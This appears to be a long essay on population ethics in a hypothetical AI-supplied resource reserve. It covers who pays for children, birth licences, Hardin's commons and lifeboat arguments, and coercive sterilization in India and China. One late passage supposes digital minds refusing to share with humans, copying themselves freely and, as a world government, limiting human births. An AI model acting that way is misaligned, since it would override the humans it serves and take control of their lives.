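| Two | It stays constant | It grows by 8.3 billion each generation |
| Three | It grows by half each generation | It grows by half or more each generation |

With ordinary lifespans, a right to three children per couple would fill a reserve with room for 20 billion people in about 65 years, and the ten-thousandth of the Sun in about 1,500 years. A right to one child per couple would never require more room than there is at the start. If nobody died, it would require room for twice the present population, because all later generations together would be as large as the present one.

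These are the most people could demand. A right to three children requires no more resources than a right to two if enough couples have one child or none.

If the right rests on control over one's life, it covers whatever number does not seriously harm others, and the size of the reserve helps to determine that number. Let *P* be the present population, *K* the number of people the reserve can support and *n* the number of generations it has to last. With ordinary lifespans, the highest constant average number of children per woman is about

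2.1 × (*K*/*P*)^(1/*n*)

With room for 20 billion people, women could average 2.29 children for ten generations, or 2.13 for 70 generations. With the ten-thousandth of the Sun, they could average about 15 for ten generations, or 2.8 for 70. Some women could have many more than the average if others had fewer. The longer the reserve has to last, the closer the permitted average comes to 2.1, however large the reserve is.

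## Whether parents should bear the cost of additional children

A right to have children does not settle who must provide for them. If a couple is free to have a fifth child, they may still have to support it from their own part of the reserve, or everyone else may have to contribute. Philosophers call this the problem of parental justice, and most discuss it in relation to taxes, schools or carbon emissions.

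### What one more child costs other people

The cost of care is what it takes to raise a child to adulthood, including food, housing, schooling, medicine and a great deal of an adult's time. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, cites a 2011 estimate that British parents spent an average of £271,499 on each child, not counting state spending.

The cost of added members is the reduction in other people's shares when a new person gains a claim to a just share. This reduction lasts as long as the new person lives. Machines that could teach, nurse and supervise children might make childcare very cheap, but they would not change how much of a fixed reserve each new person takes.

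Suppose ten people equally share a reserve that yields 20 minimum incomes a year. If an eleventh person arrives and produces nothing, each share falls from 2 to about 1.82, and the first ten together lose exactly what the newcomer receives. They would lose nothing if the newcomer's work added 2 minimum incomes a year.

People whose work has value may contribute at least as much as they use. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti (2023), in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, quote the economist Nancy Folbre's list of those who gain when parents raise children well. Employers get productive workers, the elderly get the taxes that pay for their pensions, and everyone gets law-abiding neighbours. If AI systems did the work and supplied the income, most of these gains would disappear.

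Hodgson (2025), in *Parental justice*, expects that even if robots did most jobs, people would still need emotional support from other humans, and a just society would need human judges and political representatives. He also thinks, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that people could hardly see their own lives as meaningful if no generation came after them. But a population of constant size would meet all these needs, and each child beyond the number needed to maintain it takes a full share of the reserve.

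### The argument that parents should pay

The American legal scholar Eric Rakowski made the best-known case for charging parents in his 1991 book *Equal Justice*. It has four premises:

1. Everyone already has a just share of resources.
2. Parents have a child by choice, or through carelessness they could have avoided.
3. The child has the same claim to a share as anybody else.
4. Nobody should have to accept less than a just share because of what other people chose to do.

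The child's share must therefore come from its parents. Rakowski writes that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". If they were, a birth would be bad luck for the whole community, and everyone should share the cost.

Hillel Steiner would also hold parents liable for the costs of their choice to have another child, since each additional child would reduce everybody's payment from the global fund he proposes.

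Paula Casal and Andrew Williams agree that a child's resources should ideally come from its parents' shares alone, but they also count the child's contributions. If it adds as much to other people's resources as it takes, its parents have imposed no burden on them. However, Casal and Williams hold that people who receive a benefit owe something for it only if the producers intended to benefit them and made a sacrifice to do so. Most parents have children for their own fulfilment and consider themselves better off for having them, so they may owe compensation for burdens without having a claim to payment for a surplus. Similarly, a man whose bonfire ruins his neighbour's washing owes something for the damage, but he can't charge passers-by for enjoying his roses.

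Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, derives parents' liability from the child's right to equality. If a child starts life with below-average prospects, other people have to help it, or they lose help they would otherwise have received. Vallentyne calls these losses equality costs and holds that whoever voluntarily created the child must cover them, so a woman who becomes pregnant through rape has no such duty. Otherwise, he argues, one person could clone millions of offspring whose lives were barely worth living, and equality would require everyone else to support them until all were poor.

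The cloning example shows that people may not multiply without limit at others' expense. It is much weaker evidence that parents should pay for a first child, because a rule that shared the cost of one or two children and charged parents for the rest would also stop the cloner.

Vallentyne's duty could also be expensive for parents. A newborn owns nothing, so in a world without wages it starts below average until somebody gives it a share. If the average person has five times the minimum, parents who provide only the minimum don't cover the equality costs.

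### Whether equality requires parents to pay

Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, accepts that parents might have to pay, but denies that this follows from a belief in equality. Egalitarians object when one person is worse off than another through no choice of their own. If a birth lowers everyone's income, including the parents', from 2 to 1.82, nobody has become poorer than anybody else. The parents have the pleasure of raising the child, but childless people could have had that too if they had an equal opportunity to become parents.

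In one of Elford's examples, Isobel applies for a job that Abi has already applied for. This makes Abi worse off through no choice of her own, but Isobel does nothing unfair. Justifying a charge on parents therefore requires a separate principle about when people must bear the costs they create.

Elford's reply is weakest when the people who lose out are children, because a five-year-old whose share shrinks when the neighbours have a sixth child has had no opportunity to start a family.

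The philosopher Serena Olsaretti makes a different objection in *Children as negative externalities?* (2017), and it matters more for a human reserve. Rakowski complains that parents force other people to settle for less than their fair shares. Olsaretti replies that he assumes what he needs to prove, because what counts as a fair share is still an open question. A fair share may already leave room for people born later. If negotiators set aside enough for ten billion people when eight billion were alive, the next two billion would take nothing that belonged to anybody else. Rakowski's argument would apply only to children beyond the planned number.

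### Whether other people owe parents a contribution

Olsaretti had gone further in a 2013 article, "Children as Public Goods?", arguing that childless people should share the cost of care. Welfare states deliberately spread the benefits of child-rearing among all citizens, though they could reserve them for parents, for example by giving parents higher pensions. Olsaretti therefore calls children "socialized goods". She argues that people who have to bear costs for the benefit of others have an enforceable claim against those others, so the childless owe parents a contribution.

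Hohl's *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* (2020) raises two objections. First, children who grow up to pay for pensions will also draw them. If generations stay the same size and taxes and benefits don't change, an additional person takes out as much as they pay in, so there is no surplus to share. Second, the principle is too broad, because it would entitle every taxpayer to compensation from the people who benefit from their taxes.

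Hohl's point about pensions applies even more strongly to a reserve. A person who lives on the reserve without earning contributes nothing and draws a share for life, so an additional child does not replace even what they draw.

Childless people still benefit from the next generation. Casal and Williams would answer that parents want children anyway and gain from having them. Tomlin doubts that this means childless people owe parents nothing. He imagines a town of a hundred people. Ten of them defend it, losing 10 units each, and every inhabitant gains 11 units from the defence. Each defender ends up one unit ahead, but the other 90 gain 11 units each without contributing, which seems to be the kind of free-riding that fairness condemns.

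Shields (2025) argues in *Children as Public Goods* that if the childless owe anything, they owe less than most theorists have assumed. On this view, they owe a fair share of the cost of the cheapest generation that would provide a substantial public benefit and could be produced without violating anyone's rights. Parents may have more children than that generation requires, but they can't make others pay for the additional ones, because they could then increase other people's debts whenever they liked.

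On Shields's account, if a country could attract skilled immigrants for less than it costs to raise children, the childless might owe only the lower amount. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti reply that parents who provide the benefit still have a claim in fairness, even if immigrants could have provided it more cheaply. The same dispute would arise if machines could supply the care and company that the old now get from the young. Neither argument justifies making everyone pay for children who add nothing to the public benefit.

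### Charging the children, or putting it to a vote

Tomlin suggests that children might repay part of the cost of their care once they grow up, since they benefit from it more than anyone. They need this care for an acceptable life, are too young to consent to it, and can't wait for it until they are older. He compares them to the people in the film *The Matrix* whom machines keep in a dream. Rescuers can't ask these people for permission, but could reasonably ask them for a contribution afterwards.

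One objection is that parents created the need for care. Tomlin answers with two cases. If Bart knocks Lisa unconscious, he must pay her medical bills. If he risks his life to save her from drowning and she then needs treatment, he does not have to pay for it, even though she would have died without him and never needed treatment. Tomlin thinks creating a child is not like knocking someone out, as long as being born does not harm the child.

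His proposal covers only the cost of care. It could not cover the cost of added members, because a daughter who repaid other people for her share of the reserve would end up with a smaller share. Even repaying the cost of care requires an income above the guaranteed minimum, which people without wages may not have.

Hodgson thinks the debate starts in the wrong place, because choosing to do something is different from having to pay for it. A mother in a coma is not to blame for failing to drive her child to school, but she may still owe the fare to a neighbour who paid for a taxi. Hodgson thinks what parents should pay depends on what their role would involve in a just society, and would define that role by considering children's interests first.

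A just society needs enough births to sustain its institutions, but not so many that they overwhelm schools and hospitals. Between those limits, Hodgson would let citizens vote for a target birth rate and use subsidies or charges to reach it. Leaving the rate to individual choice would give a couple with eight children more influence over it than a couple with none.

On this view, a charge is a way to influence the birth rate, and its size need not match what the child costs others. The same reasoning supports paying parents in a country with too few births, and charging them enough to stop growth when a reserve is close to exhaustion. Hodgson's approach is gentler on parents than Rakowski's if a small charge would stop growth, but it could be much harsher if many people would pay almost anything for another child.

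### Ann, who consumes, and Pearl, who has children

Ann and Pearl are neighbours of the same age. Ann has decided never to have children and spends her money on flights and a heated swimming pool. Pearl has two children and may have more. Suppose each woman receives 4 minimum incomes a year from the reserve, ignoring the children's father. If Pearl must provide one minimum income for each child, she keeps 2 for herself while Ann spends all 4 on herself. Under Rakowski's argument, Pearl has no complaint, because each woman has used 4 minimum incomes.

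Pearl's defenders can reply that raising a child is more than a taste because it creates a relationship that nothing else can replace. A just society should therefore secure the opportunity for everybody, as it does with education. Ann has that opportunity too, but she has no claim to extra money for leaving it unused, just as healthy people have no claim to money for staying out of hospital. This reply, like the right to have children, is strongest for a first child.

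This suggests a compromise in which everyone contributes to first children and parents pay for any others. Ann and Pearl have 8 minimum incomes between them. One would go to Pearl's first child, and the two women would split the other 7 equally. After paying for her second child, Pearl would have 2.5 and Ann 3.5. Ann would give up half a minimum income and still be richer than Pearl.

In *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, Olsaretti and Trifan (2025) reach a similar result for carbon emissions without claiming that parenthood has special value. They reject the view that having a child and living extravagantly are wrong for the same reason, that both use more than one person's carbon budget. They argue that every society needs some children, so everyone should contribute to the carbon budgets of the number needed. They think this probably covers one child per family. Each adult's budget is also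 already reduced to leave room for future people, who will be somebody's children. Deducting that room from parents' budgets again would count it against them twice.

Olsaretti and Trifan accept that Pearl may have strong reasons to have fewer children if people like Ann emit too much and climate change threatens serious harm. She would then be making up for Ann's excess rather than her own. These reasons would be weaker in a reserve with enforced shares, because Ann could not take more than her share.

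The emissions attributed to a child depend on a moral decision about whose emissions to count. One estimate for an additional American child is 9,441 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 56 tonnes in Bangladesh. Such estimates can include part of the emissions of later descendants. Suppose a parent is responsible for half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on. If every couple has two children, each generation adds one lifetime of emissions to the parent's total, which never stops growing. A reserve could not charge parents this way. It makes more sense for parents to be responsible only for their own children, who will be responsible for theirs.

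### Licences, bonds and endowments

The American economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth licences in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each young woman would receive 22 certificates, enough for 2.2 children, and could buy, sell or give them away. Ten certificates would permit one birth. A woman could sell all 22, while one who had two children would have two certificates left and need eight more for a third.

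Tradable birth licences solve a problem that the philosophical arguments leave open. If a community needs an average of 2.1 children per woman and many women have none, nobody can tell which woman's third child is one too many. Under a licence scheme, an authority sets the total number of children, and women decide who has them by trading licences. But the money paid for a licence goes to the seller and does not support the child.

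A bond and an endowment both provide for the child directly. A bond is a deposit, so parents could get back whatever the child didn't need, for instance because the child earned a living, while an endowment belongs to the child. If human labour had no value, children would need the whole bond, so the two would differ little.

If the reserve yields the same income every year, the safest endowment is a permanent claim on one minimum income a year. A lump sum can cost less than the lifetime income it provides only if it earns interest, which would have to come from outside the reserve or from other people's shares, because saving does not make a fixed reserve yield more. At 2 per cent interest, for example, 40 years' worth of the minimum would support someone for 80 years. The reserve can provide only as many permanent claims as it yields minimum incomes each year. Since everyone needs a claim,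 an endowment requirement effectively caps the population at that number while people obey the rule, although it does not limit the size of any particular family. When people die, their claims can support someone new.

The rule's effect on a family depends on its wealth. Suppose a poor couple holds 4 claims and a rich couple holds 20, and each adult must keep one. The table shows the parents' remaining income under an endowment requirement and two alternatives. Under the licence scheme, each couple starts with two licences and can trade them at half a minimum income a year, and a common fund supports the children. Under the proportional charge, for each child, parents pay a tenth of their original income into a fund that provides the endowments.

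| Rule | Poor couple, one child | Poor couple, three children | Rich couple, one child | Rich couple, three children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment of one claim per child | 3 | Not allowed | 19 | 17 |
| Tradable licences | 4.5 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Proportional charge | 3.6 | 2.8 | 18 | 14 |

Under the endowment requirement, a first child costs the poor couple a quarter of their income and the rich couple a twentieth. The poor couple can have at most two children, and the rich couple 18. Licences treat the poor couple better, since they gain by having one child and can afford a third, but the rich would still find it easier to buy more licences.

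The proportional charge takes the same fraction from everyone, but it may not raise enough. If the poor couple has three children and the rich couple has one, the fund receives 3.2 claims but needs 4. If the poor couple has one child and the rich couple has three, the fund has a surplus.

Vallentyne considers the objection that his theory is hard on the poor. If people are poor because of their own choices, he thinks they have no complaint. If they started with less than others, equality already entitles them to help, and that help should take account of what children will cost them.

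His answer works for one generation, but family size creates inequality in the next. Suppose two couples start with ten claims each. One has a single child, who inherits all ten, and the other has four, who inherit 2.5 each. If the children marry people from similar families, one new couple will hold 20 claims and another only 5. The poorer couple can endow at most three children, because of choices their parents made. Equality would entitle them to help, but that help would have to come from people in smaller families, who would then be paying for the large family one generation later.

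### Whether payment before birth spares the child

Any penalty on parents after a birth also affects the child. If two adults and three children live on five minimum incomes, a fine of one minimum income leaves 0.8 of one for each person. Britain's two-child limit, which Shields mentions, had a similar effect. It withheld some benefits for third and later children, who had no say in how many siblings they had.

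Payment before birth avoids much of this. If a trustee holds the endowment, the child has its minimum whatever happens to its parents' money. If a couple cannot pay and so never conceive, no child is left without the minimum. The couple bear the loss, and they may want a child more than anything else they could buy. The loss may also be permanent, because people who need twenty years to save for an endowment may by then be unable to have children.

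Older siblings still become worse off when another child is born. When the poor couple has one child, three people live on 4 minimum incomes, or 1.33 each. After a second birth, four people share the same 4, so the first child's standard of living falls to the minimum, and the endowment prevents it from falling further.

Letting parents borrow the endowment would help poor couples have children while they are young. But they would have to repay the loan while raising the child, so the child would again bear part of the cost.

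Requiring parents to pay before birth also fails to protect children whose parents did not pay. Contraception fails, and some people would ignore the rule. Officials can recover the money afterwards only from parents who have more than the minimum themselves. If the parents don't, either everybody else contributes or the child goes without the money. If others contribute, some parents will learn that they need not pay, and the population can exceed what the endowments were supposed to allow. Even if unfunded births added only 2 per cent to each generation of an otherwise constant population, it would be 22 per cent larger after ten generations and four times as large after 70.

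## Hardin's arguments from the commons and the lifeboat

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in two essays, "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) and "Living on a Lifeboat" (1974), that a society could not support every child and also let parents decide how many to have.

### The herdsman's calculation

"The Tragedy of the Commons" describes a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman considers adding one animal to his herd. He will keep everything he earns from selling it, so Hardin puts his gain at nearly +1. The animal also leaves less grass for the rest, but all the herdsmen share that loss. If the total loss is 1 and there are 100 herdsmen, he loses only 0.01, so he still gains by adding the animal. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

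The total damage from each new animal, *L*, grows as the pasture fills. The group becomes poorer once *L* exceeds the owner's gain of 1, but the owner still profits until *L* exceeds *N*, the number of herdsmen. With 100 herdsmen, each has a reason to keep adding animals until a new one does damage worth 100 times his gain from it.

Hardin then argued that if every family lived only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no interest in how many children anyone had. A welfare state feeds those children, so their parents pass much of the cost on to others. He worried especially about a family, religion, race or class that might have many children to gain power. He concluded that freedom to breed, combined with an equal right to the commons for everyone born, leads to ruin.

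This step is weaker for children than for cattle. A herdsman can sell as many animals as he can raise, so he gains about as much from the hundredth as from the first, whereas most parents want only a few children. The calculation shows that sharing the cost of raising children removes one reason to limit family size, but not that people will want large families.

### Conscience and coercion

Hardin did not think appeals to conscience could solve the problem, because people who ignore them have more children than people who respond. If children take after their parents, each generation includes fewer people who would respond. Hardin took the idea from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin and added that the argument holds whether parents pass on the attitude through genes or upbringing.

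Suppose half of all couples heed an appeal to have fewer children and have 1.5 on average, while the other half have three. If all children follow their parents' example and marry people like themselves, the restrained group shrinks from half of the population to a third after one generation and to 3 per cent after five. But as in the model by Arenberg and colleagues, the outcome depends on how many children of large families have large families themselves.

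Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. He wrote that nobody enjoys paying taxes, but people accept compulsory ones because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. He did not say how many children a couple should be allowed or what the penalty should be.

Hardin said that families would have to give up the right to decide their own size. Supporters of the 1967 statement on family planning derived this right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hardin replied that people who love the truth must openly deny the Declaration's validity. He compared his discomfort to that of someone in 17th-century Salem who denied that witches existed. He could instead have accepted the Declaration and denied that it implies this right.

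A majority vote might not make the coercion mutual, because people who have finished having children could vote for a limit that would not affect them. Hardin raised a related problem in his second essay. If a country cut births to make room for immigrants, he noted, the burden would fall mainly on would-be parents. He suggested that restricting who could vote on such decisions might be fairer. In a reserve whose members lived for centuries, people who already had their children could outnumber would-be parents many times over.

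### Fifty people in a boat for sixty

In *Living on a lifeboat*, Hardin (1974) compares each rich nation to a lifeboat. The boat carries fifty people and has room for ten more, and a hundred swimmers are asking for help. If the passengers take everyone, 150 people crowd into a boat for 60, and all of them drown. If they take ten, they lose their margin of safety and must decide which ten to save. Hardin would admit nobody. He grants that this is unjust, and tells passengers who feel guilty to give up their seats. Whoever takes such a seat will not feel guilty, so conscience gradually disappears from the boat, even though inheritance plays no part.

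Reproduction makes sharing harder. Hardin compares 210 million Americans, whose numbers double every 87 years, with 210 million people in poorer countries, whose numbers double every 21 years. At those rates, after 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3,540 million people in the poorer countries, so each American would have more than eight people to share with.

Hardin uses the same reasoning against a world food bank, to which countries would contribute according to their means and draw on according to their needs. He argues that without outside help, a population that has outgrown its food supply shrinks after a bad harvest. With help, it continues to grow, and the next shortage affects more people. He compares the aid to a ratchet, which allows movement in only one direction, and expects the process to end in total collapse. He adds that rulers who can count on a rescue have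 little reason to store grain in good years.

A reserve with per-capita indexing would resemble this food bank, since outsiders would contribute more whenever the human population grew. But Hardin opposed sharing only when population size was not controlled. He imagined a country that permits 1.5 million births a year and wants to admit 100,000 refugees. He thought it could do so safely by permitting only 1.4 million births the following year.

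### Which premises hold inside a human reserve

Whether a reserve is a commons depends on how people divide it. A fixed total is a commons if every newborn has an equal claim on it. An endowment requirement makes the reserve more like a fenced pasture. Dividing the reserve among groups by their head counts in a base year separates the groups' shares, but each share is still a commons within its group.

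Parents would probably pass more of the cost of raising a child on to others than they do in a welfare state. Today they pay for much of a child's upbringing out of their own wages. If a guarantee covered the child's needs and machines did most of the care, parents might give up little except time.

Armstrong (2025), in *Lifeboats and their problems*, objects that a lifeboat cannot meet everyone's basic needs, whereas the world today could, so starvation results from political choices. Humans who had used all of a 0.01 per cent share would be in a similar position, short of resources while other parties held 9,999 times as much. Their limit would come from a treaty, which could be changed, although total resources would still be finite.

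Hardin's argument also requires that people have nowhere else to go. *From spaceship to lifeboat* (2026) places the Apollo photographs within an existing habit of describing the Earth as a closed and fragile vessel. Space travel would let people leave, but not fast enough to keep up forever with growth at a steady percentage rate. Armstrong points out that people in a lifeboat normally expect to leave it, but nobody would come to rescue the people of Earth. Passengers may accept harsh rules for a week that they could not reasonably be asked to accept for a thousand years.

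Hardin's lifeboat analogy fits a reserve worst in its treatment of the swimmers, because a swimmer who is turned away drowns, while a child who is never conceived suffers nothing. Limiting births is therefore much easier to defend than turning away refugees. Once a child is born, however, it is already in the boat, so Hardin's advice to admit nobody no longer applies.

### Managed pastures and falling birth rates

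Many shared pastures and fisheries have lasted. Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons* notes that Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can manage such resources without orders from above. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have called his pasture an "unmanaged" commons. The correction does not refute his argument about births, because a managed commons still has rules about how much each member may take, but it does mean that those rules need not come from a powerful state.

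Hardin's forecasts held up less well than his logic. In 1974 he wrote that world population was growing by more than 2 per cent a year, with no sign of slowing. The growth rate had already peaked, and it is now below 1 per cent. He also warned that India might have 1,200 million people by 2001 and that they would not be grateful for the growth. The census that year counted about 1,030 million, and life expectancy was over ten years higher than in 1974.

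The worldwide fall in fertility also counts against Hardin's case for coercion. China and India used force at times, but fertility fell in most countries that did not, and the economist Amartya Sen has argued that coercion achieved little that education and voluntary family planning could not.

Rwanda is a useful test because its fertility was once so high. University of Colorado Boulder (2019) reports that fertility fell from 6.1 to 4.6 children per woman after the government made family planning a priority and the mass media changed men's attitudes to contraception. Rwanda achieved this without cutting welfare. In Nepal, women tend to want more children where resources are scarce, because children help to collect firewood and animal feed. Scarcity there encourages births, contrary to Hardin's ratchet.

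The ecologists William Murdoch and Allan Oaten, who worked at Hardin's university, argued in "Population and Food: Metaphors and the Reality" (1975) that poor parents have good reasons to have many children, since children work, support their parents in old age, and often die young. Those reasons weaken when infant deaths fall and poor families gain schooling, health care and a secure income. Murdoch and Oaten pointed to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Costa Rica, where birth rates were already dropping quickly. In their view, aid that reached the poor could slow population growth, while withholding food would prolong the insecurity that leads parents to have large families.

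Fertility has fallen for another fifty years, which supports Hardin's critics, although correlations between countries cannot separate the effect of food aid from the effects of schooling or contraception. Their evidence is less reassuring about a human reserve because it concerns people moving out of poverty, and people in a generous reserve would already be out of it. They would not need children for labour or for support in old age, so a bigger guarantee could not reduce births by removing those needs, and it might increase births by making children easier to afford.

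### What the passengers may owe the swimmers

Hardin treats the passengers as the boat's rightful owners. According to a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, if the passengers had stolen the boat from the people in the water, they would have no right to insist that the swimmers be the ones to drown, and might have to give up their places.

Hardin anticipated the complaint. He accepted that Americans without Native American ancestry are "the descendants of thieves", but said that returning the land would leave more than 200 million people with nowhere to go, and that Europeans had no better title to theirs. The law sets time limits on old claims to avoid this kind of disorder. His reply is a fair objection to handing back a whole continent, but there are many other ways to compensate people. Armstrong adds that Hardin never asks whose work built the rich countries' boat.

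Onora O'Neill, who then published as Onora Nell, used the same image to reach a different conclusion. In *Lifeboat Earth* (Nell, 1975) she starts from the widely accepted right not to be killed without justification. If a boat has enough food for all, people who distribute it so that one passenger starves have killed that person and cannot claim the death was unavoidable. If the world economy distributes food in this way, those who benefit share the blame, and she concludes that they have a duty to try to prevent and postpone famine deaths.

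Armstrong notes that she expected "global insufficiency" of food, a forecast that proved as wrong as Hardin's. Her argument does not depend on that forecast and is strongest when there is enough for everyone. If a reserve could still support all its members, a rule that left the children of a fast-growing community to starve would kill them, whatever their parents had done. Some deaths might be unavoidable once the reserve was truly full, but the people who had let it fill up could share the blame.

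### Hardin on immigration and race

Hardin says his case against immigration concerns only quantity, and he asks readers to assume that immigrants and natives are of exactly equal quality. His other statements make it hard to believe that numbers were his only concern. In a 1997 interview quoted by the Southern Poverty Law Center, he called a multiethnic society a disaster and gave this as a reason to restrict immigration. The acknowledgements of *Living within Limits* (Hardin, 1993) thank the Pioneer Fund, which is known for funding research that claimed to find inherited differences in intelligence between races.

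Bad motives are a reason to check where an argument treats groups differently, though they do not refute it. Hardin counts people and ignores how much each of them consumes. He gives average incomes of nearly $5,000 a year in the United States and about $200 in poor countries. On those figures, the 3,540 million people who he said would swamp the lifeboat would have a combined income of about $710 billion, less than the roughly $1,050 billion of the 210 million Americans in 1973.

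The herdsman's calculation does not depend on any of this, since it involves neither race nor nation and works the same way whoever owns the extra animal. The lifeboat argument depends much more on its division between insiders and outsiders. If all humans share one reserve and have equal claims on it, nobody is an outsider, and only the point about commons remains. If the reserve were split between peoples, the division would return, and each people could describe its own children as passengers and its neighbours' children as swimmers.

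### If AI systems supplied the boat

In a reserve supplied by AI systems, humans might not be the passengers in Hardin's lifeboat. He describes a meeting in Hawaii where someone asked the speaker how the islanders could shut out their relatives in Japan. The speaker answered that they had no right to give away land they hoped to leave to their grandchildren. Digital minds that produced nearly all the wealth could make the same argument against supporting more humans, because every additional human would leave less for their own successors.

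Humans could answer that they built the first AI systems, and that the land, energy and knowledge behind the new wealth were originally theirs. They would be claiming part of the boat as owners, not asking for charity. But Hardin's reply about stolen land would count against them, because after a few generations the AI systems could say that the original owners were dead and that reopening old claims would cause chaos. Humans who wanted to keep an ownership claim would therefore do well to write it into the agreement at the start.

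Hardin feared that resources would pass from people who reproduce slowly to people who reproduce quickly. Digital minds could copy themselves in minutes, so humans would be the slower group, and his argument would give humans a reason to refuse to share with digital minds.

Hardin thought that everyone could share one vessel only if it had a captain, meaning a world government with power over reproduction. AI systems strong enough to supply a reserve might also be strong enough to serve as that government. But if they limited human births while copying themselves freely, the coercion would not be mutual, as Hardin required.

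## What coercive population control did

Hardin wanted coercion that a majority of the people affected had agreed to, but the governments best known for using force to reduce births did not ask for agreement. In India, China, Peru and Greenland, officials decided that other people should have fewer children and sent doctors, police or party workers to enforce that decision.

### India's sterilization drive

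In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency that suspended many civil liberties for 21 months. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, adopted family planning as one of five personal causes. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who thought the other four, which included planting trees and teaching people to read, were too humdrum to make anyone a charismatic leader.

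India's sterilization drive began in April 1976. The central government gave each state a target, the states divided their targets among districts, and the districts gave quotas to teachers, police officers and clerks, who could lose pay if they brought in too few people. Many of these officials refused licences, ration cards or building plots to men without a sterilization certificate. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and took its men away, many of them to have vasectomies.

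India's target for 1976–77 was 4.3 million sterilizations, and doctors carried out about 8.3 million, roughly three quarters of them on men. In September 1976 alone they sterilized 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to an article in The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that doctors had sterilized unmarried people. Outlook India notes that the drive fell mainly on the poor and lower castes.

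The sterilization campaign prevented far fewer births than these numbers suggest. Officials with quotas often brought in older men who already had all the children they wanted. India then had about 21 million births a year, so even if every operation had prevented one later birth, the total would have been less than five months' worth. The birth rate was about 34 per thousand people in both 1976 and 1981.

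Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and sterilizations fell below one million in the following year. Later governments relied mainly on sterilizing women, and vasectomy has been rare in India since.

### China before and after 1980

In the early 1970s the Chinese government began a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Fertility fell from about 6 children per woman to about 2.75 by the end of the decade. The one-child policy began only in 1979–80. If fertility under that policy eventually settled near 1.5, the share of the whole fall that came before it was

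(6 − 2.75) / (6 − 1.5) ≈ 0.72

or nearly three quarters.

Persuasion alone does not explain that earlier fall. In *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), the sociologists Martin King Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong describe the 1970s campaign as already highly coercive, with birth quotas and pressure on women to accept abortions and sterilization. Longer schooling for girls and falling child mortality would also have reduced births somewhat.

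The Communist Party's leaders decided to go further. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, they relied heavily on Song Jian, a missile scientist who had projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Couples now needed a permit for each birth. Officials commonly required women to have an intrauterine device (IUD) after one child, and one spouse to undergo sterilization after two. Parents who broke the rules could lose their jobs or owe fines worth several years' income. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, though some of the patients would have wanted the operation anyway.

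The leaders retreated the following year. Most rural provinces eventually allowed a second child if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities generally faced looser limits. On average nationwide, the rules permitted about 1.5 children per couple, so the name "one-child policy" was never quite accurate.

### The claim of 400 million averted births

Chinese officials long claimed that the one-child policy had prevented some 400 million births. They assumed that the birth rate would otherwise have stayed near its old level or followed its old trend, and subtracted the actual births from that projection. Whyte, Wang and Cai object that this calculation starts in 1970, about a decade before the policy existed. It also ignores the decline that would have happened anyway. In Thailand, which had no birth limits, fertility fell from more than five children per woman in 1970 to below two in the mid-1990s.

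Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published as an independent researcher, defended a similar total in 2017 with a different method, estimating what China's population would have been if its fertility had followed that of other countries. Using Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme, as the comparison, he estimated that birth restrictions since 1970 had left China with 360 million fewer people by 2015. Using 16 countries selected by critics of the official figure, he estimated 520 million fewer, and attributed about 400 million of these to the one-child programme. He expected these numbers to double by 2060, because the people who were not born would have had children of their own.

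*Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017) reports that some demographers wanted the journal to withdraw Goodkind's article. Wang and Cai complained that projections like his put population totals ahead of the people being counted. This is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but it does not show that the totals are wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on whether it includes descendants. Goodkind argues that without the penalties, most mothers over the last 25 years would have had two children, half a child more than they did. China had roughly 18 million births a year in that period, so a third more would have added 6 million a year, or 150 million in all. The rest of the 400 million must come from the 1980s, when his comparison countries still had much higher fertility, and from the children the missing people would have had.

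Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, built a "synthetic China", a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble China before the controls began. They used the mixture's fertility to estimate what China's would have been without the controls, and found that the campaign of the 1970s had a large effect and the one-child limits had very little. Goodkind replied that their model implied a population 70 million *smaller* without the one-child limits, and asked how a policy that hardly changed childbearing could have done all the harm they acknowledged. The second point is a good objection to an effect near zero, since many women had abortions they did not want, but it is much weaker support for the figure of 400 million.

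China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, yet fertility has since fallen to about one child per woman. Critics of the 400 million figure can point out that couples evidently did not need a law to keep their families small. Goodkind answers that decades of enforcement changed what parents wanted. If so, a population limit might keep reducing births long after its repeal. Nobody can observe a China without the policy, so every estimate depends mostly on the choice of comparison countries. An effect in the low hundreds of millions by 2015 seems plausible, and most of the uncertainty concerns the 1980s.

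The policy's effect on the sex ratio is also disputed. Without interference, parents have about 106 boys for every 100 girls. China's reported ratio rose from about 108 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the mid-2000s, which implies that about 12 per cent of the expected girls were missing. Some were alive, but their parents had hidden them from the registrars. Others died of neglect or, increasingly, were aborted after ultrasound showed their sex.

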